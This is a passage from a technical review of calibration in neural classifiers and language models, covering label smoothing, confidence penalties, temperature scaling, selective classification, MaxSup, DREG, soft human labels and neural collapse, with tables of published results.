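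The limit also applies to confidence over the whole vocabulary, while MMLU requires a choice among four answers. With a gap of 12 between the top answer and each of the other three, confidence among the four can reach 99.998%, regardless of vocabulary size. The observation that smaller LLaMA3 models gain less still stands, but the limit alone does not explain it.

### The same penalty in 42 languages

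In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), Huang, Lu and colleagues followed up these experiments using the same three instruction datasets. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-2B on two multiple-choice exams, one in 29 languages and the other in 42. Tuning made the models overconfident even in languages that the tuning data are unlikely to contain. In Yoruba, for instance, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

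Smoothing the tuning data at α = 0.1 lowered the average ECE in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and exam. On the 42-language exam, tuning Llama-3.1-8B on Tulu3 raised its ECE from 0.023 to 0.073 without smoothing and to 0.038 with it. Tuning Gemma2-2B on OpenHermes raised its ECE from 0.051 to 0.317 without smoothing, but lowered it to 0.044 with smoothing. In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset on that exam, the model tuned with smoothing was still less well calibrated than before tuning, so smoothing mostly limited the damage from tuning.

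The formula for an ideal model does not predict this improvement. At α = 0.1, an ideal Gemma2-2B would reduce the probability of every word by a tenth and then add 0.1/256,000, or less than one in two million. Huang, Lu and colleagues calculated confidence by normalizing the model's scores over the possible answers. This cancels the reduction, and the addition is too small to change confidence much. The improvement must therefore come from how smoothing changes the training of a real network, probably by limiting overfitting to the instruction data.

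This effect is indirect and can fail. The researchers describe the benefit as consistent across individual languages, but their detailed results include exceptions, mostly for Mistral-7B. When this model was tuned on Alpaca, its ECE in Amharic was 0.144 without smoothing, 0.204 at α = 0.1 and 0.321 at α = 0.2. Its accuracy stayed near 25%, about what guessing among four answers would achieve, while its entropy fell, so the penalty had made the model more confident in a language it could barely use. In Czech, the ECE rose from 0.196 to 0.231 and then 0.285. In English, α = 0.1 improved calibration, but α = 0.2 cut accuracy from 54% to 47%.

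A second group of exceptions involves models that needed little correction. Mistral-7B tuned on OpenHermes had an ECE of only 0.042 in Bengali, 0.043 in Persian and 0.054 in Greek. Smoothing at α = 0.1 raised these to 0.049, 0.048 and 0.067. Each increase is small enough to be noise, but image classifiers show larger ones.

### Matching the penalty to the error

Suppose a penalty lowers a model's average confidence by 10 points. A model that was 12 points overconfident ends up only 2 points overconfident, but one that was 3 points overconfident ends up 7 points underconfident, more than twice its original error.

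Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) saw this reversal when they trained six image classifiers with a confidence penalty of fixed strength, β = 0.1. They added random noise inside each network and averaged 25 predictions per image. They calculated ECE separately for each class and then averaged the results, so that overconfidence in one class could not cancel out underconfidence in another.

| Dataset and network | No penalty | Confidence penalty | Temperature scaling |
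|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-34 | 2.4% | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| SVHN, DenseNet-121 | 2.9% | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 4.5% | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 10.1% | 8.5% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 20.5% | 14.6% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | 32.4% | 15.6% | 12.9% |

The penalty reduced calibration error in the three networks that began above 10% and increased it in the three that began below 5%. Temperature scaling reduced the error in all six and left less error than the penalty each time, because it measures the error on separate images before correcting it.

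The damage on SVHN is larger than the penalty alone would cause in an ideal model. If one of ten classes has a true probability of 95% and the other nine split the rest equally, an ideal model would report about 91.5% for that class at β = 0.1. Something else in the training, perhaps the added noise, probably lowered confidence further.

*Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery* (2025) describes a similar problem in networks applied to photographs of the seabed. Label smoothing often increased ECE by making the networks underconfident, and temperature scaling then brought ECE back to roughly its original level. The paper advises checking a model's calibration before adding any penalty.

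The best strength depends on how hard the task is. Wang, Feng and Zhang tried five values of α between 0.01 and 0.09 on four datasets in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). On SVHN, where the plain network was 95% accurate, α = 0.01 gave the lowest ECE. On CIFAR-10, where it was 90% accurate, the best value was 0.05. On CIFAR-100 (65% accuracy) and 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts (73%), it was 0.09, the highest they tried. As they added training data for CIFAR-10, the network became more accurate and the best strength kept falling, both for smoothing and for the two other penalties they tested.

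Settings that worked for one generation of models may therefore be wrong for the next. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that vision transformers, a newer design, are better calibrated from the start than the convolutional networks in most of these experiments. It also notes that label smoothing applies the same α to every example, even when annotators disagree more about some labels than others.

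Some newer methods vary the strength of smoothing instead. *FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026) adjusts it for each training example at each step. The method estimates the network's confidence from the total size of its internal activations, compares that estimate with a running average, and smooths more or less accordingly. The strength ranges from almost zero to twice the usual α, so the method can reduce underconfidence only by smoothing less. The paper reports lower calibration errors than recent alternatives on several image collections, with no loss of accuracy.

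### After both models are recalibrated

A network trained with even a well-chosen penalty can look well calibrated at first but be harder to correct afterwards. The plain network may then be better calibrated once engineers have recalibrated both. Wang and colleagues tested this by training image and text classifiers with cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the size of the logits, five times each, and applying temperature scaling to all of them. The table gives average ECE for the plain and smoothed networks.

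| Dataset | Plain, before | Smoothed, before | Plain, after | Smoothed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03% | 1.84% | 0.72% | 1.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% | 2.72% | 0.95% | 2.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% | 2.27% | 1.35% | 1.37% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82% | 5.85% | 3.11% | 5.22% |

Before temperature scaling, label smoothing had a lower ECE than the plain network on all four datasets. After scaling, its ECE was higher on all four, although the difference on CIFAR-100 was negligible. Focal loss also had a higher ECE than the plain network on every dataset after scaling. The logit penalty did too on three datasets, but it had the lowest ECE on 20 Newsgroups, at 2.71%. Wang and colleagues had chosen the penalty strengths using ECE on the test data, which gave the penalized networks an advantage in the comparison before scaling.

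The temperatures suggest why the order changed. On CIFAR-10, a temperature of 2.51 removed nearly all of the plain network's calibration error. The smoothed network needed a temperature of 0.96, which is almost no change, because its average confidence already matched its accuracy. A single temperature for every image could not correct its remaining error, which varied with the level of confidence. The network was still overconfident on the images where its confidence was lowest.

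Wang and colleagues believe that penalties erase information about which examples are hard. They measured each training image's difficulty by the point in training after which a network always classified it correctly. Without smoothing, the top logits covered a wide range and differed somewhat between images learned early and those learned late. Smoothing squeezed the logits into a narrow range where the two groups overlapped. They also calculated the lowest ECE that any temperature could achieve at each stage of training. With smoothing, this figure began to rise partway through training, and it rose earlier and further when α was larger. They conjecture that networks learn easy examples first, and that the penalty then limits confidence on those while the network learns the hard ones.

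A narrow range of logits does not by itself show that a network has lost information, since multiplying the logits by a constant would widen the range again. The overlap between easy and hard images is stronger evidence, but Wang and colleagues show it only in charts of training images. They also tried histogram binning, which replaces the confidence figure in each group of predictions with the accuracy observed there. Afterward, the ECEs of the plain and smoothed networks on CIFAR-10 were much closer, at 0.74% and 0.94%, so smoothing no longer had a calibration benefit after recalibration. But histogram binning can bring ECE close to zero even when confidence carries no information, so these figures cannot show whether the smoothed network had also lost the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Testing that requires a measure of refinement.

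If penalizing confidence makes a network harder to recalibrate, rewarding it might make recalibration easier. Wang and colleagues designed an inverse focal loss, which gives extra weight to examples the network already classifies with confidence. This usually made the initial overconfidence worse, but after temperature scaling it produced a lower ECE than plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It did not help on SVHN, and on 20 Newsgroups, the dataset with the fewest training examples, ordinary focal loss at a mild setting did best. When the networks were recalibrated with histogram binning instead, there was no clear trend. The best loss evidently depends on the data, even when recalibration is available.

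Penalties also have practical drawbacks. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), who propose their own recalibration method in *h-calibration*, object that penalties require retraining, can reduce accuracy and have no guaranteed connection to calibration error. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the focal loss setting with the best initial ECE on 20 Newsgroups cut accuracy from 73% to 59%. Temperature scaling cannot reduce accuracy, because it never changes the top answer, and it worked well with as few as 1,000 held-out images.

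However, temperature scaling needs labeled examples that resemble the cases the model will be used on, and Bahavan and colleagues cite evidence that it performs poorly when the data change. Penalties might work better in such cases. For languages missing from the instruction data, smoothing usually improved calibration without any labeled examples in those languages. A temperature chosen on English questions might have worked just as well, but Huang, Lu and colleagues do not report that comparison. Wang and colleagues did not test their networks on changed data and leave that for future work.

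## Whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones

Singh and colleagues measured refinement with AUROC and calibration with ECE in image classifiers trained with plain cross-entropy and with several penalties. The table gives some of their AUROCs. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are networks of different designs, and CUB-200 is a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

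| Dataset and network | Plain | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 90.9% | 76.0% | 88.3% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 73.5% | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 92.1% | 73.6% | 92.8% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 82.0% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 87.1% | 81.4% | 86.8% | 86.6% |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 86.1% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
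| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 86.8% | 85.1% | 86.4% | 85.2% |

Label smoothing lowered AUROC in every comparison, and by far the most on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-50, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one about 6% of the time after plain training and 27% after smoothing. Smoothing also worsened the network's calibration, raising ECE from 2.7% to 3.8%.

The results for VGG-16 are easier to misread. Smoothing slightly improved its accuracy, ECE and Brier score, but its AUROC fell by 15 points. The Brier score improved despite this loss because the gain in calibration outweighed it. The pattern persisted on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of images that other researchers collected in the same way as CIFAR-10. There, smoothing cut the ECE of VGG-16 from 16.3% to 11.3% but also cut its AUROC from 83.4% to 74.1%.

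### Why the losses differ so much

The confidence penalty did much less damage than label smoothing, partly because it was much weaker. Singh and colleagues used α = 0.05 for smoothing on the CIFAR datasets and β = 0.1 for the confidence penalty. For a CIFAR-10 image whose label the network has memorized, the smoothed loss is lowest at 95.5% confidence, with the correct logit 5.3 above the rest, while the loss with the confidence penalty is lowest at 99.96%, with a gap of about 10. The confidence penalty also improved calibration the least, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that it was weak. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a confidence penalty strong enough to fix calibration would leave AUROC intact.

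Overfitting may explain some of the difference between datasets. The plain network classified 99.99% of its training images correctly on CIFAR-10 but only 78% on ImageNet. Smoothing pulls memorized images towards the same confidence, but many ImageNet training images remained difficult for the network, so their confidences still differed. Singh and colleagues suspect this is why the trade-off was milder on ImageNet. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because smoothing lowered AUROC by only 2 to 6 points on CIFAR-100, where training accuracy was 99.4%.

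The comparison was also flawed because the training schedules differed. On the CIFAR datasets, Singh and colleagues cut the learning rate (the size of each training step) by a factor of 10 at two stages of training when they used label smoothing or focal loss, but by a factor of 5 for plain training and the confidence penalty. The schedule alone is unlikely to have caused a 20-point fall, since focal loss had the same schedule as label smoothing and ResNet-50 fell only 1.4 points with it.

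### A formula that does not hold

Singh and colleagues also derive a formula linking ECE to AUROC. Its first step is sound: if a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. They then replace the accuracy with

π(1 − π)(2r − 1) + 1/2

where π is the share of answers that are right and r is the AUROC. This expression comes from research on two-class problems. Here it gives the average accuracy of a second classifier, which uses the network's confidence to guess whether each answer is right, over all possible thresholds. The accuracy of the network itself is simply π.

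The error is large. For the plain ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, π is 0.957 and r is 0.938, so the expression gives an accuracy of 0.54. That would make the ECE about 45%, but the measured ECE is 2.7%. The expression can never exceed 0.75, however accurate the network is.

The formula implies that better separation lowers calibration error by itself. Forecasters A and B are a counterexample, since both have an ECE of zero but their AUROCs differ widely. The measured AUROCs do not depend on the formula, so the counterexample does not affect them.

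### Letting a model decline to answer

AUROC matters most in selective classification, where a model answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise refers the case to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If the model tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, raising the threshold lowers the risk quickly.

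Xia and colleagues trained two kinds of network on ImageNet and a third to label every pixel in photographs of city streets. They changed only α between training runs, which avoids the flaw in the earlier comparison. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the models answered everything. But as the confidence threshold for answering rose, the smoothed models soon became less reliable than the plain ones, and more so at higher α. When no more than 1% of their answers could be wrong, the smoothed ImageNet models could answer almost nothing. In one street scene, both networks mistook part of a sidewalk for road, but only the smoothed network ranked this among its most confident predictions.

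Smaller experiments gave similar results. A smoothed network made fewer mistakes than a plain one in classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The effect was weaker on two tables of customer data, perhaps because the networks could learn those simpler problems thoroughly.

Many published models may have this weakness. Xia and colleagues found label smoothing in the training code of EfficientNet, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, three widely used families of image classifiers. Label smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that some papers don't mention it. Xia and colleagues suggest that it partly explains why earlier surveys found accurate models that were surprisingly poor at selective classification.

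### Why smoothing disturbs the ranking

An ideal smoothed model would keep its answers in the right order, so the explanation has to involve inputs that the model has not learned well. Xia and colleagues start from the slope of the loss with respect to each logit. For plain cross-entropy it is pₖ − qₖ, and smoothing replaces the true probability qₖ with (1 − α)qₖ + α/K. The difference between the two slopes is

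α(qₖ − 1/K)

For the top answer, the true probability qₖ is the chance that the answer is right, or 1 − P_error. Smoothing therefore adds α(1 − P_error − 1/K) to the slope of the top logit. Training moves a logit against its slope, so this addition pushes the top logit down, more strongly when the answer is more likely to be right.

Suppose α is 0.1, there are 1,000 classes and the network reports 90% confidence on two images. Its answer is actually 95% likely to be right on the first image and 50% likely on the second.

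| True chance of being right | Slope, plain | Added by smoothing | Slope, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.050 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 50% | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.450 |

Smoothing pushes the better answer down almost twice as hard as the worse one. The difference is even larger with ordinary training labels. If the top answer matches the label, smoothing adds a slope of α(1 − 1/K), which lowers the top logit. If it doesn't match, smoothing adds a slope of −α/K, which raises the top logit very slightly.

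Smoothing has a more modest effect on the full slopes. With or without it, training lowers the worse answer's logit much faster than the better one's. Smoothing shrinks the difference between the two slopes from 0.450 to 0.405, a reduction by exactly the fraction α. The argument therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size, since a correction that is a tenth weaker does not obviously account for a model that can answer almost nothing at 1% risk.

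Measurements on new images support the mechanism, though. Xia and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with the same reported confidence. In the smoothed networks, the wrong answers had higher top logits, as expected. In the plain networks, the top logits were roughly the same for both.

The argument also implies that the harm will be greatest on unfamiliar inputs. To test this, Xia and colleagues trained ResNet-50 only on photographs, then ran it on a mix of 40,000 ImageNet photographs and 50,889 sketches of the same kinds of object. They looked at the 10% of its answers with the highest confidence, 9,088 in all.

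| | Plain | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches among the 9,088 | 1,148 | 1,666 | 2,280 | 2,362 |
| Errors on photographs | 94 | 174 | 225 | 258 |
| Errors on sketches | 74 | 296 | 549 | 647 |
| Total errors | 168 | 470 | 774 | 905 |

The error rate among the most confident answers rose from 1.8% without smoothing to 10.0% at α = 0.3, even though smoothing improved accuracy over the whole collection. Most of the extra errors were on sketches. A vision transformer had the same problem to a lesser degree, with errors rising from 125 to 548.

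*To Smooth or Not?* proposed using a negative α, which would reverse the extra push. Xia and colleagues show that the loss then keeps falling, with no lowest point, as the probabilities of the wrong answers approach zero. They could not get such training to run stably.

### Recovering the ranking from the logits

Cattelan and Silva introduced a repair in 2024 that needs no retraining. It replaces the reported confidence with a different score. An engineer subtracts the average logit from every logit, then divides the top one by a measure of the size of the whole set:

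score = z_top / (Σₖ |zₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p is a whole number. Xia and colleagues tried values from 1 to 8 and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of labeled images.

This logit normalization works because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose the three leading logits out of 1,000 are 14, 12 and 11 for one image and 16, 14 and 13 for another, and all the others are zero. Reported confidence is 84% for both images, because the gaps between the leading logits are the same and the other 997 logits barely affect the result. With p = 5, the normalized scores are 0.893 and 0.883. The second image has the higher top logit, which is a sign of error in a smoothed network, and it gets the lower score.

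Normalization brought the smoothed networks close to the plain ones in selective classification and changed the plain ones little. That fits the explanation, since a plain network's top logit gives no extra information about errors once its confidence is known. But normalization did not fully fix the problem. In one street scene, a large mislabeled area still ranked among the most confident predictions afterward.

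The labeled images served only to choose among eight values of p, so most of the missing information must already have been in the logits. The network could still separate right answers from wrong ones after smoothing, but its reported confidence no longer fully reflected that ability.

The complete set of probabilities still contains this information. Anyone with all 1,000 probabilities at full precision could take their logarithms and get the same score, because the calculation subtracts the average logit. But most users see only the top probability. Entropy, which summarizes the whole set, was no better than top probability at ranking the smoothed networks' answers. The normalized score is also not a probability, so users can use it to choose which answers to withhold but not to estimate how likely an answer is to be right.

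A more general way to look for unreported information is to train a second model to predict the first model's loss on each input. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares such a predictor with the first model's own entropy. It proves that the ranking error is at most the square root of twice the best predictor's advantage. If no predictor does much better than the entropy, the model's confidence already ranks answers almost as well as possible. A large advantage suggests that the ranking is poor.

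Singh and colleagues tried a related method on plain VGG-16 networks, training an extra branch to estimate whether each answer was right. This raised AUROC from 85.2% to 86.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 92.50% to 92.55% on CIFAR-10, so the branch separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than the reported confidence did. They did not try it on smoothed networks, where Xia and colleagues' results suggest that the gain would be larger.

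### Penalizing the top answer

If the trouble comes from treating right and wrong answers differently, a penalty that treats them alike might avoid it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, rewrite the term that label smoothing adds to the loss as

α(z_correct − z_average)

The term is proportional to the gap between the correct logit and the average logit. It splits into two sums, one over the logits below the correct one and one over the logits above it:

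(α/K) Σ_below (z_correct − zₖ) + (α/K) Σ_above (z_correct − zₖ)

The first sum is positive, and training reduces it by bringing the correct logit closer to the logits below it. Zhou and colleagues call this regularization. The second sum is negative and appears only when the model is wrong. Training makes it more negative by widening the gap between the correct logit and the wrong ones above it, so they call it error amplification.

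Suppose a picture shows a cat and the logits are 5 for dog, 3 for cat, 1 for fox and −1 for horse, with an average of 2. With α = 0.1, smoothing adds 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.10 to the loss. The regularizing part is 0.025 × (2 + 4) = 0.15, and the error-amplifying part is 0.025 × (3 − 5) = −0.05. Raising the logit for dog would reduce the penalty by making the error-amplifying part more negative.

Their remedy, MaxSup, applies the penalty to the highest logit whether or not it is the correct one:

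α(z_top − z_average)

In the example, the penalty is 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.30, and training can reduce it by lowering the logit for dog. When the model is right, MaxSup and label smoothing are identical. The table gives the slope of the whole loss, including cross-entropy, for the two largest logits.

| Logit | Plain | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (wrong) | 0.865 | 0.840 | 0.940 |
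| Cat (correct) | −0.883 | −0.808 | −0.908 |

All three losses correct the mistake by lowering the score for dog and raising the score for cat. Label smoothing does this slightly more weakly than plain training, and MaxSup slightly more strongly. "Error amplification" therefore fairly describes one part of the penalty, but not the training as a whole.

Zhou and colleagues tested the parts of label smoothing separately by training a small vision transformer on ImageNet. Plain training reached 74.21% accuracy and label smoothing 75.91%. The regularizing part alone reached 75.98%, the error-amplifying part alone 73.63%, and MaxSup 76.12%. Removing the error-amplifying part from label smoothing gained only 0.07 points, less than this network's usual variation between runs. MaxSup's advantage was clearer in later experiments that gradually strengthened the penalties. ResNet-50 reached 77.7% with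 MaxSup, 76.9% with label smoothing, and 76.4% with neither. MaxSup also preserved more of the variation among images of the same class in the network's internal representations.

However, these experiments measured accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues did not test MaxSup with AUROC or in selective classification. They did test calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where MaxSup had a slightly lower ECE than label smoothing but a worse cross-entropy, so its probabilities were less accurate overall. The paper's text and table give different figures for this test, but both lead to the same conclusion.

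In theory, MaxSup should disturb the ranking less than smoothing does, because it penalizes two images with identical logits equally, whether the top answer is right or wrong. The confidence penalty also treats them equally, since it depends only on the model's probabilities. This could be another reason the confidence penalty did little harm to AUROC.

### Penalties that vary by example

Penalizing confidence equally on right and wrong answers avoids one distortion, but it doesn't help the model distinguish the cases that warrant doubt. Some newer methods are designed to do that by applying the penalty only where it seems necessary.

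*ACLS* (Park, Noh and colleagues, 2023) penalizes the top logit only when it is more than a fixed margin above the lowest one, and pushes it down harder as the gap grows. With a margin of 10 and a strength of 0.1, a gap of 9 incurs no penalty, while a gap of 12 adds 0.2 to the slope of the loss. A second, weaker term raises logits that are too far below the top one. ACLS had a lower ECE than label smoothing on ImageNet, but Park and colleagues did not measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

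ACLS adjusts its penalty to how confident the model is, not to whether that confidence is justified, so a right answer and a wrong answer with the same logits get the same penalty. It mainly limits extreme confidence and leaves ordinary confidence alone. It can occasionally change the answer, because lowering the top logit may drop it below one that was nearly as high. Park and colleagues saw this for 0.29% of images in the last round of training on a smaller version of ImageNet.

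A model's mistakes during training are a more direct guide to where it should be unsure. In *Selective Learning*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) propose DREG, which ranks the examples in each small training batch by loss. It treats a fixed share with the highest losses as too hard and trains the model towards uniform probabilities on them, ignoring their labels. It trains on the rest with plain cross-entropy and no penalty. An example that moves between the two groups during training gets a mixture of both treatments.

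To test DREG, Han and colleagues built a dataset with known hard cases, CIFAR-8-2. They kept eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and gave each image from the other two a random label from the eight. CIFAR-80-20 does the same with 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. About a fifth of the images in each dataset can be classified correctly only by luck. They also tested DREG on photographs with altered backgrounds (ImageNetBG), photographs of food (Food101) and tissue scans from a hospital that had supplied no training data (Camelyon17).

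The table shows how far each method's selective classification fell short of a perfect ranking at the same accuracy. The measure is the area between the actual and ideal risk-coverage curves, in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Plain | Confidence penalty | Label smoothing | DREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-8-2 | 1.84 | 2.67 | 5.01 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-80-20 | 4.60 | 4.44 | 3.90 | 3.19 |
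| ImageNetBG | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.34 | 0.89 |
| Food101 | 1.62 | 1.63 | 2.21 | 1.46 |
| Camelyon17 | 3.41 | 3.42 | 4.41 | 2.83 |

DREG ranked answers best on all five datasets. The confidence penalty usually made little difference, and label smoothing made the ranking worse on every dataset except CIFAR-80-20. Results on CIFAR-8-2 and Camelyon17 varied a lot between runs, so some of the differences there are uncertain.

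DREG also lowered confidence where it should have, on the randomly labeled test images in CIFAR-8-2. No model can average more than about one correct answer in eight on those images. Expected calibration error (ECE) on them was 56% for the plain network, 36% with label smoothing and 10% with DREG.

The method depends on high loss being a sign that an example is too hard. But rare, learnable examples can also have high loss, and DREG may teach the model to give up on them. Engineers must also choose what share of examples to treat as hard, and they usually won't know the right share in advance. Han and colleagues prove that DREG has a lower calibration error than label smoothing, but only for a simple two-class model whose training starts close to the right solution.

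Outlier exposure uses separate data to teach a model when to be unsure. Engineers add outliers, which are examples that belong to none of the classes, and train the model to assign every class equal probability on them. The model learns the ordinary examples without a penalty. Equal probabilities make sense for outliers because no class is correct. Han and colleagues object that the range of possible outliers is enormous, so any collection may differ from what the model later encounters.

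Detecting unfamiliar inputs also differs from detecting likely mistakes. A photograph can clearly belong to one of the classes a model was trained on and still be hard to classify. Xia and colleagues tested the energy score, a popular measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and found it much worse than reported confidence at identifying wrong answers. Success at detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect its own mistakes on ordinary ones.

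### Learning from human disagreement

Disagreement among people can also show which cases are uncertain. If 62 of 100 people choose one label, 25 another and 13 a third, those shares can serve as the training target. With enough people, cross-entropy on these soft labels remains a proper score for predicting how people would answer. Training then lowers confidence only on cases where people disagree.

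In 2019, Peterson and colleagues trained models on soft labels for CIFAR-10 images, each based on the judgments of about 51 people. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports that these labels improved both calibration and robustness. It also notes that studies in this line of research had not tested label smoothing, which has no annotation cost, at a range of strengths to see whether it could do as well.

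Kohli's own experiment made that comparison on a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The data contained 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. Kohli trained the same language model on the majority label, on smoothed labels at five strengths and on the share of people who chose each label. The main measure was the correlation between the entropy of the model's probabilities and the entropy of the human labels, which shows whether the model is less certain where people disagree more.

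| Training target | Entropy correlation | Distance from human shares (KL) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.487 | 0.226 | 0.036 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.1 | 0.487 | 0.182 | 0.049 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.460 | 0.177 | 0.099 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.446 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Human shares | 0.643 | 0.136 | 0.098 |

Smoothing brought the probabilities closer to the human shares on average, but no strength of smoothing noticeably improved how well the model distinguished ambiguous pairs from clear ones. At α = 0.3, every pair gets a target of 80%, 10% and 10%, whether people agreed unanimously or were evenly split. Stronger smoothing helped on some pairs by harming others. At α = 0.5, the smoothed model was slightly closer to the human shares than the soft-label model on the most ambiguous third of pairs (a distance of 0.143 against 0.167), but much further away on the clearest third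 (0.265 against 0.121).

Because the soft-label model was both trained and tested on human disagreement, Kohli used new sentence pairs for testing to guard against an unfair advantage. The conclusions also held when Kohli trained on labels from 80 of the people and tested against labels from the other 20. The gap between soft labels and smoothing was even larger in a second language model.

The ranking by ECE was almost the opposite, with the majority-label model best and the soft-label model well behind, because ECE counts the majority label as the only right answer. If people split 62%, 25% and 13% across three labels and the model gives the most popular one 62%, ECE treats that answer as certainly right and the model as underconfident. Choosing a training method by ECE would therefore penalize a model for reporting real ambiguity.

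Soft labels are expensive because several people must label each pair, and the number needed depends on how the labels will be used. About 10 people per pair were enough to get most of the reduction in average distance from the human shares. The entropy correlation took 20 to 50 people to level off, because it depends on how many people choose the less popular labels.

Human disagreement also reflects only one source of uncertainty. Soft labels teach a model to recognize sentence pairs that are ambiguous to everyone. But a model may also be uncertain about a pair on which all 100 people agree, because it hasn't learned something they know. The soft label is then the same as the ordinary one, and training on it pushes the model towards certainty.

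## What happens to the model's internal representations

The layers of a classifier before the last one turn an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that is 2,048 entries long in ResNet-50. The last layer holds another vector of the same length for each class, called the template. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, usually with a small constant, to get the logit for that class. If smoothing removes information from a model rather than just lowering its confidence, the change should be detectable in the feature vectors.

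### A template for each class

Müller and colleagues treat a logit as a measure of distance. For a feature vector h and a template wₖ,

‖h − wₖ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 h·wₖ + ‖wₖ‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in softmax, and the templates usually have similar lengths. A higher logit therefore means the feature vector is closer to that class's template. If two logits differ by 3, the squared distances differ by about 6.

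Ordinary training pushes the correct logit far above the others but, unlike smoothing, doesn't constrain how the others compare with one another. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* that, for any given probability of the correct answer, the smoothed loss is lowest when the wrong answers share the remainder equally. Suppose there are four classes, α is 0.1 and a network gives 92.5% to "cat" for a picture of a cat. If it gives 6.5% to "lynx" and 0.5% each to "truck" and "ship", the smoothed loss is 0.41. If it gives 2.5% to each, the loss is 0.35. The ordinary loss is 0.08 either way. Smoothing thus penalizes the network for giving "lynx" a higher probability than "truck", even though a cat looks more like a lynx.

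With ten classes and α = 0.1, the label-smoothing loss on a training image is lowest when the correct logit is 4.5 above each of the others. At that minimum, the image's feature vector lies close to the template for its class and equally far from the templates for the other nine.

### Two poodles and a fish

To see whether real networks behave this way, Müller and colleagues took three classes at a time, found the plane through their templates, and projected the feature vectors of 100 images per class onto it. An image's position on this plane depends on the differences between its three logits, so the plot omits any variation that does not affect those differences.

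A network trained without label smoothing represented CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, automobiles and birds as three broad clusters. With label smoothing at α = 0.1, the clusters were tight and lay at the corners of a regular triangle. Accuracy was almost the same, at 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it.

In the most revealing case, Müller and colleagues took two similar ImageNet classes, toy poodles and miniature poodles, and a very different one, the tench, a freshwater fish. In the network trained without label smoothing, the two poodle clusters lay side by side, and individual images varied continuously in their distance from the tench cluster, so the plot showed how much each poodle resembled a tench. In the network trained with label smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc at about the same distance from the tench, and this information was almost gone. Both networks were 80.9% accurate.

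### How much one logit difference reveals

Müller and colleagues also estimated the loss using mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. They took 300 training images of airplanes and 300 of dogs, and measured how much the difference between the airplane and dog logits reveals about which of the 600 images the network was given. If every image had its own value, the mutual information would be ln 600, or 6.4 nats. If all the airplanes shared one value and all the dogs another, the difference would identify only the class, and the mutual information would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which equals one bit.

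The estimate started near zero, rose quickly and then declined slowly. It declined more with smoothing, to only slightly above ln 2 late in training. By this measure, the network first learned to tell the images apart and then largely stopped doing so.

The measure rests on several simplifications. A trained network is deterministic, so without noise even a tiny difference between two logits would identify an image perfectly. Müller and colleagues got the noise from data augmentation, the random cropping and mirroring of training images. They averaged over five altered copies of each image and assumed that the logit difference follows a bell curve of the same width for every image. The estimate shows whether the differences between images are large compared with the effect of cropping. Shrinking all the logits by a constant factor would not change it, so the decline isn't a side effect of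 lower confidence. But the estimate covers only one of the 45 pairs of classes and a single number from each image, and much of what distinguishes one airplane photograph from another, such as the color of the sky, doesn't affect how certain the answer should be.

### Neural collapse

Tight, evenly spaced clusters also appear without smoothing if training lasts long enough. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho named this pattern neural collapse. It develops when training continues after a network already classifies its training images correctly, and it has four parts:

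- The feature vectors of all images in a class converge on one point, the class mean.
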